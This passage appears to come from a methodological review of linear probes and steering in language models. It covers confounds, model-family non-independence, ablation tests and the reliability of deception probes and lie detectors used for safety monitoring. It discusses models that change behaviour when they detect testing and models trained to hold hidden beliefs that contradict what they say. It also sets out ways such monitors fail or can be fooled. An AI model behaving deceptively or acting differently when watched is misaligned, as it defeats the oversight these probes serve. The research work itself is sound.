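The result held on the 1B Llama model but not on the 3B model, so a researcher who tried only one of them would have reached a conclusion about Llama that depended on which one they chose. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, attention heads and coordinates, so those features alone don't determine the outcome either.

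The Pythia models allow a more controlled comparison because their developers trained them all on nearly the same data with the same general recipe. The three with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, while the other six scored between 0.21 and 0.38. No other Pythia model in the study has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate the effects of layer count and head count. In one of the three, the signal reached 0.314 early in training and later fell to 0.106, even as the model kept getting better at predicting text. More flexible probes did not recover the signal.

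Differences between families are less certain. A permutation test of these differences gave p = 0.053, and several families contributed only one model. Researchers need to test several sizes from each family for this signal, since a single model may not represent the rest of its family.

### Every model reads the same prompts

Neither design changes the prompts on its own. Suppose again that all the deceptive examples are dialogues and all the honest ones are multiple-choice answers. Any competent language model encodes that difference, so a researcher who fits a new probe on each of 20 models will probably get 20 near-perfect scores. The 11-model study of evaluation awareness has this limitation.

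A probe that detects only prompt format should also transfer well between models. A map fitted on neutral text aligns features that both models encode, and format is one of the easiest features to encode. With relative representations, a dialogue will tend to lie closer to other dialogues than to multiple-choice questions in every model.

A probe can transfer successfully on a task that requires little more than vocabulary. In Alpman and Altun's study, a transferred probe detected prompt injections from a familiar dataset with an AUROC of 0.990, but a text-only TF-IDF classifier scored 0.996. On JBB-Behaviors, a set of harmful and harmless requests, the transferred probe scored 0.95 and TF-IDF only 0.76, so there the probe used more than vocabulary. The probe's scores alone would not show this difference between the tasks without the TF-IDF baseline.

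The shared confound can also be something the models compute, such as confidence. In Carmichael's study, probes on 14 models from six families all predicted errors before any controls. Controlling for confidence removed 60% of the correlation with errors on average, and at least 44% in every model. Without that control, the result would have replicated in all six families and overstated the signal in each.

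Testing a probe on a new model family shows whether a result depends on one model, but not whether it depends on the prompts. Testing both takes a crossed design, in which the researcher scores the probe on a new model family and a new prompt family at the same time. Bakker and Louizos's safety task comes close to this design. The table averages their results over the two datasets.

| | Same dataset | Other dataset |
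|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| New model | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Changing the model lowered the score by 0.06, and changing the dataset lowered it by 0.13. A study that changed only the model would have missed the larger loss. The average in the last cell combines a score of 0.651 for probes trained on BeaverTails and tested on Toxic-chat with 0.796 for the reverse. Most of the new models came from the same family as a source model, so a full test with held-out families might show larger losses.

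*Rift* (2026) tests deception probes across model families and prompt templates. It first used relative representations to transfer probes between three model families, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.98. All the lies in that test came from one role-play template, so the probes could have been detecting its phrasing. The study then changed the template and the model family together, and the probes still detected the lies. This is good evidence that the probes don't depend on one template. But if both templates instruct the model to lie, a probe that detects the instruction would also pass.

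### Why five models may count as two

Models are not independent, as *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out, though researchers often treat each one as a separate observation. Developers typically train them on similar data, such as the web archive Common Crawl, and newer models learn partly from text that older models generated. Some models also start from another model's weights.

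Relationships between language models show up in what they write. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts a method for building family trees from genes and recovers known relationships from model outputs alone. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the unusual answers that 105 models gave to one-word questions. Of the 93 models with at least one relative in the set, 56 were most similar to a relative, compared with about 43 expected by chance.

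A model's name does not reliably indicate its ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture that came from six separate training runs, so models with the same architecture can have independent origins. Models with different names can also be related, as with Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral AI model that turned out not to be independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

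In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) found that probes could predict how hard people find mathematics problems, with rank correlations of up to 0.88. They count 60 models from 18 families. But the FineMath and OpenMath models build on Llama 3.1, the Qwen-Math models build on Qwen2.5, and the best probe came from a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so the number of separate lineages is much smaller than 18.

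We can estimate how much this matters. Let n be the number of models, mᵢ the number in family i, and ρ the correlation between the results of two models from the same family. If different families are independent, the average result is as precise as one from this many independent models:

n² / Σ mᵢ(1 + (mᵢ − 1)ρ)

For three Llama models and two Qwen models, this equals 25 / (5 + 8ρ).

| Correlation within a family (ρ) | Effective number of models |
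|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.9 |

The effective number is closer to two than to five once ρ exceeds about 0.27. Carmichael's results for Llama show that models in the same family can also differ sharply, so ρ depends on what the researcher measures. Two families also provide too little data to estimate ρ well. But a second Llama model, like the one used to confirm the pooling experiment, generally adds less than a full observation.

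The same problem affects significance tests. If the results on five models are independent, a method with no real advantage has a one-in-32 chance of showing a gain on all five. But if the models come from only two families, and models in the same family always agree, there are only two independent results and the chance rises to one in four.

Pairs of models make the overcounting worse, since six models give 30 ordered pairs. In Alpman and Altun's study, the simple probe beat logistic regression by 0.038 on TruthfulQA. The 95% interval excluded zero when they resampled pairs of models (0.020 to 0.041), but included it when they resampled the source and target models instead (−0.025 to 0.074).

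### How pooling families can reverse a correlation

Pooling data from different model families can also create a relationship that exists in no single family, or reverse one that exists in every family. Suppose a researcher asks whether models whose evaluation-awareness probes score higher behave differently in tests, and measures how often each model changes its behaviour in a test and how often it mentions being tested.

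| Family | Probe's AUROC | Changes its behaviour | Mentions the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 40% | 10% |
| A | 0.65 | 45% | 20% |
| A | 0.70 | 50% | 10% |
| B | 0.80 | 10% | 40% |
| B | 0.85 | 15% | 50% |
| B | 0.90 | 20% | 40% |

Within each family, the probe's AUROC has a correlation of +1 with changes in behaviour. Across all six models, the correlation is −0.79, because family B's models have higher AUROCs but change their behaviour less. The correlation between AUROC and mentions of the test is zero within each family and +0.88 across all six models. Anything else that differs between the families, such as their training data, could produce these pooled correlations.

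*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether the similarity of two African languages inside a model predicts how well training on one helps the model find names in the other. The correlation was −0.18 across all 396 combinations of model and language pair, but it was positive within each of the three models (+0.60, +0.37 and +0.51). The model with the highest similarity values was also the worst at the task overall.

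Groupings other than model family, such as language, cause the same problem. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), the correlation between one feature of the activations and the outcome fell from 0.296 to 0.061 after controlling for the language of the text. Another feature seemed unrelated to the outcome, with a correlation of −0.009, but the same control changed the correlation to −0.127.

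The remedy is to compare within groups before combining the results. *Before Attention Sinks Form* ranks prompts only against others in the same model and layer. In its pooled analysis, hidden states improved predictions up to about four layers ahead. Within each combination of model and layer, the gain in average precision was 0.107 for a window of two layers and 0.053 for three, but −0.021 for four. For correlations across models, as in the made-up example, this remedy needs several models from each family, because a correlation within a family can't be calculated from one model.

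## Whether the model uses what the probe reads, and when that matters

None of the tests so far shows whether the model uses the property that a probe reads. This matters for the claim that a model gives a false answer because it represents a statement as false, but not for the claim that a model represents truth. Testing the causal claim requires changing the representation and checking whether the answer changes.

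### Removing a direction and adding one

Let u be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Ablation removes an activation's component along u:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

Steering adds a multiple of u instead. The version in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* scales the addition to the length of the activation:

h′ = h + a|h|u

Here a sets the steering strength. If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4). Steering with a = 0.2 gives (4, 4), because |h| is 5. The model then continues its computation from h′, and the researcher compares its behaviour with its behaviour in an ordinary run. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the component along u, while steering tests whether increasing that component is enough to change the behaviour.

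*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tested both steering and ablation on a direction that distinguishes English from Chinese in Qwen 3.5-2B. Steering towards Chinese at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in the output to 0.994. Ablating the direction while the model was writing Chinese had little effect in the early and middle layers, but at layer 24, the last, it cut the share from 0.890 to 0.176. The effect may be weak in earlier layers because later layers rebuild what the ablation removed.

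An intervention shows a direction's effect only on the behaviour that the researcher measures. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the same steering to four models while they filled in questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions controlled the questionnaire answers and the task behaviour. A researcher who measured only the questionnaires could conclude that a direction controls risk-taking when it mostly controls what the model reports about its risk-taking.

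### Why researchers compare with random directions

Any sufficiently large intervention changes a model's output, so researchers repeat it with a random direction of the same size. In the language experiment, the share of Chinese in the output was 0.027 with the random direction, so the size of the intervention alone did not cause the change of language.

The control can also overturn a conclusion. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* steered three models towards "unknown", a direction that separates questions a model can't answer from those it can. The random directions had the same side effect, measured as the average change in next-word predictions on neutral sentences. The table shows how often steering turned uncertain wrong answers into "I don't know", and how often it corrected wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly in at least one of five other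 attempts.

| Model | Extra abstentions, "unknown" | Extra abstentions, random | Answers corrected, "unknown" | Answers corrected, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 points | 7 points | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 points | 9 points | 3% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 points | 1 point | 3% | 9% |

The abstentions are mostly specific to the direction, but the corrections are not. Without the control, Llama's 11% correction rate might have looked like the recovery of knowledge already in the model. The paper explains the corrections as small shifts between nearly tied answers. Each correction rate is based on only 33 to 71 questions.

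For ablation, a random direction is a weak control unless the activations vary about as much along it as along the probe's direction. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing, and removing almost any probe direction will do more damage. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, therefore also removed random directions matched for this variation. This reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 0.4% of its value, so where removing a probe's direction did serious damage, the damage was specific to that direction.

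### Good probes can be poor steering directions

The direction that best detects a property often differs from the one that changes behaviour most. For example, suppose one coordinate equals y + n, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and n is noise, and a second coordinate equals n alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves y. Its direction is (1, −1), although the two classes differ on average only in the first coordinate. Steering along (1, −1) moves the first coordinate 71% as far as an equally long step along (1, 0), and it needlessly changes the second coordinate.

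*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that the best probes for truthfulness had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. But when side effects were equal, steering along these probes shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference between class averages. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as that difference. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies conflicting instructions, the direction that best separated the classes scored only 0.156 for successful steering and caused refusals and repetition. An average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, scored 0.530.

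A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a property, especially in a small experiment such as Sahoo and colleagues' on reasoning modes. Two studies of whether an answer will be correct got different results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction, and none consistently changed the model's success. One of them, an adapter trained by reward, did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks, but with so few tasks, even a rise from six correct answers to nine could easily be chance. *The Confidence Manifold* tested its direction on 617 questions and found a significant effect, while a random direction and one at right angles to the learned direction had none. The models and methods also differed, so sample size may not fully explain the different results.

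### The persona study

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked whether what a truth probe reads determines a model's answers. Ghosh told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed 41% to 89% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes also scored these falsehoods as more true under the persona.

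Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. For a model whose agreement had risen from 5% to 60%, a 13% reduction in the effect would leave agreement at about 53%. If the persona had changed the answers by changing what the probe reads, removing those directions should have brought the answers back towards normal. A second truth probe, placed where the model produces its answer, correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

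Ghosh concludes that some other feature carries most of the persona's influence. Ablation had a small effect in all four model families, which makes that finding more convincing, but Ghosh acknowledges that the explanation is less certain. The results cover only linear probes, and information about truth could survive in directions that the ablation left alone. The probes may also not read truth at all. Von Klinski and colleagues had already found that some published probes fail when truth conflicts with the beliefs of a character the model is playing.

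### Why removing one direction may remove nothing

Jiang gives a two-coordinate example of how information can survive ablation. Suppose a model stores a label twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablating that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. If the model uses the second copy, its behaviour does not change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it does not need the label. If it uses the first, its behaviour collapses even though the label is still available.

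Both patterns appeared in small models that Jiang trained to keep track of a changing state, such as whether a string of digits has contained an odd number of 1s so far. After the probe's direction was ablated, a refitted probe was about as accurate as the original. In one network that counts nested brackets, the ablation reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but the refitted probe lost no accuracy.

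To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang used an existing procedure:

1. Fit a probe and remove its direction from the activations.
2. Fit a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too.
3. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance or the number of directions reaches a limit.
4. Remove all these directions while the model runs, and compare the damage with that from equally many random directions.

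On the odd-or-even task and a task about reordering items, removing one direction reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. But the models did depend on the information. Removing the whole set of directions eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%.

In the tenth combination, one training run gave a more convincing null result. Removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4% (chance was 50%), and the model still solved the task. Even in that run, the information could have survived in a form that linear probes can't detect.

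These are small networks on artificial tasks, and results varied widely between training runs. The sets can also become too large to interpret. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions from a layer of 128 coordinates eliminated 31% to 64% of the accuracy. But redundancy also occurs in language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong. Ghosh's null result would therefore be much stronger evidence if a newly fitted probe could no longer read truth after the ablation.

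### A necessity check for safety probes

In April 2026, an experimenter proposed ablation as a routine check on probes used in safety monitoring. They argued that a probe which detects well and can also steer the model might still read a confound, because a large enough push along a merely correlated direction can change behaviour. They tested refusal and sycophancy in four model families, including Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Mistral-7B. They built each direction both from the difference between class averages and by logistic regression, and then removed it.

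| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of averages | Removing the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced the behaviour | Reduced the behaviour |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced the behaviour |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced the behaviour | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed to reduce it | Failed at three of four training checkpoints |

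The experimenter's explanation is that the difference of averages can mix a causal direction with a confound such as formality or sentence length. If the confound dominates, ablation mostly removes the confound. The proposed check computes a second version of the difference after removing the direction along which examples of the same class vary most. It uses the original if the two versions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, and the adjusted version otherwise. For refusal in Gemma-2, the adjustment changed the rise of 3 points to a fall of 17.

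A probe passes if ablating the chosen direction shifts the behaviour the expected way and the 95% interval for the change excludes zero. Of 22 cases, 17 passed and five triggered an alarm.

The experimenter set the 0.80 threshold on these same cases, which cover only two behaviours. Mistral's difference of averages had an AUROC of 0.49, so that probe detected nothing and isn't an example of a good detector without a causal role. The experimenter takes an alarm to mean that no linear direction at that layer controls the behaviour. This is too strong, because the check tests very few of the possible directions and, as Jiang's results show, a model can depend on information that survives the removal of any one of them. An alarm is a good reason to doubt that the probe's direction controls the behaviour, but not to doubt that the model uses the property.

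### When the confound is the cause

A probe that passes may still read a confound, because a model can use the confound. For example, the made-up deception probe fitted on deceptive dialogues and honest multiple-choice answers had the direction (5, 1), which is mostly format. Ablating this direction changes the four kinds of example as follows.

| Example | Format and deception before | Format and deception after |
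|---|---|---|
| Deceptive dialogue | (5, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Honest multiple choice | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Honest dialogue | (5, 0) | (0.19, −0.96) |
| Deceptive multiple choice | (0, 1) | (−0.19, 0.96) |

Suppose the model writes longer answers in dialogues and uses only the format coordinate to decide this. Ablating the probe's direction removes nearly all of the difference in length, while ablating a random direction would not. A researcher who trusts the probe's label would conclude that representing deception makes the model write more. Now suppose another behaviour depends only on the deception coordinate. On deceptive multiple-choice answers, ablating the probe's direction leaves 96% of that coordinate in place, so the researcher would see almost no effect and conclude that the model does not use deception.

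In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how often interventions miss or overshoot in this way. They studied BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the missing verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". The interventions targeted the subject's number (singular or plural). They then used separate probes, fitted on data in which the two nouns' numbers were independent, to measure what had changed. They scored interventions on completeness, which is 1 if the intervention fully changed the target property, and selectivity, which is 1 if it left the other noun's number alone.

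| Method | Intervention on the subject's number | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes it (linear) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Removes it (linear) | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Switches it (linear) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Switches it (nonlinear) | 0.89 | 0.40 |

For a property with two values, a completeness of 0.33 means that the checking probe still gave one value a probability of about 83% on average after the supposed removal. INLP is the iterative procedure Jiang used, here with eight directions.

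The table covers BERT's final layer. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear methods were more reliable, and no method worked well throughout. Canby and colleagues recommend switching a property's value rather than removing the property. They add that removal may look worse than it is, because every subject in a real sentence is singular or plural, so the probes used to check the interventions were never trained on activations without number. For a deception probe, the equivalent test would check whether intervening on deception also changes the outputs of separate probes for format, length and source.

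### One vector, four tasks

Interpreting a steering effect usually involves a further assumption, that a direction has one meaning and that adding more of it produces more of the same. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed a counterexample in ordinary language models. Hewitt trained a single vector v and four strengths so that each of the four products

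α₁v, α₂v, α₃v, α₄v

steers the model towards a different task and not towards the other three. One of the tasks is to write in a negative tone. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards a task of their own, but adding both steered the model towards an unrelated third task.

A researcher can't infer that a direction represents negative sentiment just because it produces negative writing at one strength. Testing a range of strengths would expose a vector like Hewitt's, but a steady response across strengths still wouldn't rule out a confound.

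One objection is that these vectors were trained for this purpose, while probes and class averages come from the model's normal activations. Hewitt replies that averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. The objection still has some force, because the experiments prove that such vectors exist but don't show that a typical probe direction behaves this way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may act linearly, but researchers have to show that a given direction does.

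### What a predictor can ignore

Predicting behaviour does not require a causal direction. Ghosh's probe at the answer position, for example, would predict the models' answers well, although it accounted for little of the persona's effect.

A confounded probe can be the better choice. Suppose one detector reads deception and is right 85% of the time whatever the format, while another reads only format and is right whenever format agrees with the label. If format and label agree in 95% of real cases, the format detector makes a third as many errors. It becomes the less accurate of the two if agreement falls below 85%, and it is wrong almost every time if users deliberately reverse the formats.

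How well a lie detector works can depend heavily on the range of inputs. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie but poorly to other formats. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. On 13 other models, trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, the two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that reads the model's written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

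These results support using such probes to detect prompted lying, but not lying in general. Causal evidence might help a builder predict which probes will still work when the inputs change, because a behaviour that depends on a certain internal state should stay linked to it. Redundancy weakens this argument, because the model may produce the same behaviour from another copy of the information. Comparing probes that pass an ablation test with probes that fail it, on new data, would show whether the test helps predict which probes will keep working.

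### Evidence for each purpose

| Purpose | Evidence needed | What can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the model represents a property | The probe succeeds on new sources where the property and its likely confounds come apart, and beats strong predictors built from those confounds | Any effect on behaviour |
| Claim that the model uses the property | Evidence that the direction carries the property, plus an intervention that changes it, leaves correlated properties mostly alone, and affects a named behaviour more than matched random directions do | High accuracy as a detector |
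| Detector for a stated range of inputs | Error rates at a fixed threshold on representative labelled examples, a comparison with cheaper detectors, and continued checks after deployment | Knowledge of which feature the probe reads |

A detector's stated range should include the model version, the kinds of prompt and how the behaviour arises. For example, it should specify "lies the model is instructed to tell in its system prompt", because "deception" is too broad to be usable.

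Researchers also need new evidence when they use a probe for a new purpose. A company might use a deception probe as an alarm and measure its error rates carefully. When the probe flags a conversation, those error rates justify a closer look. They do not justify telling a regulator that the model believed one thing and said another, because that claim is about what the model represents. They also do not justify removing the probe's direction to try to make the model honest, because that assumes the model uses the direction.
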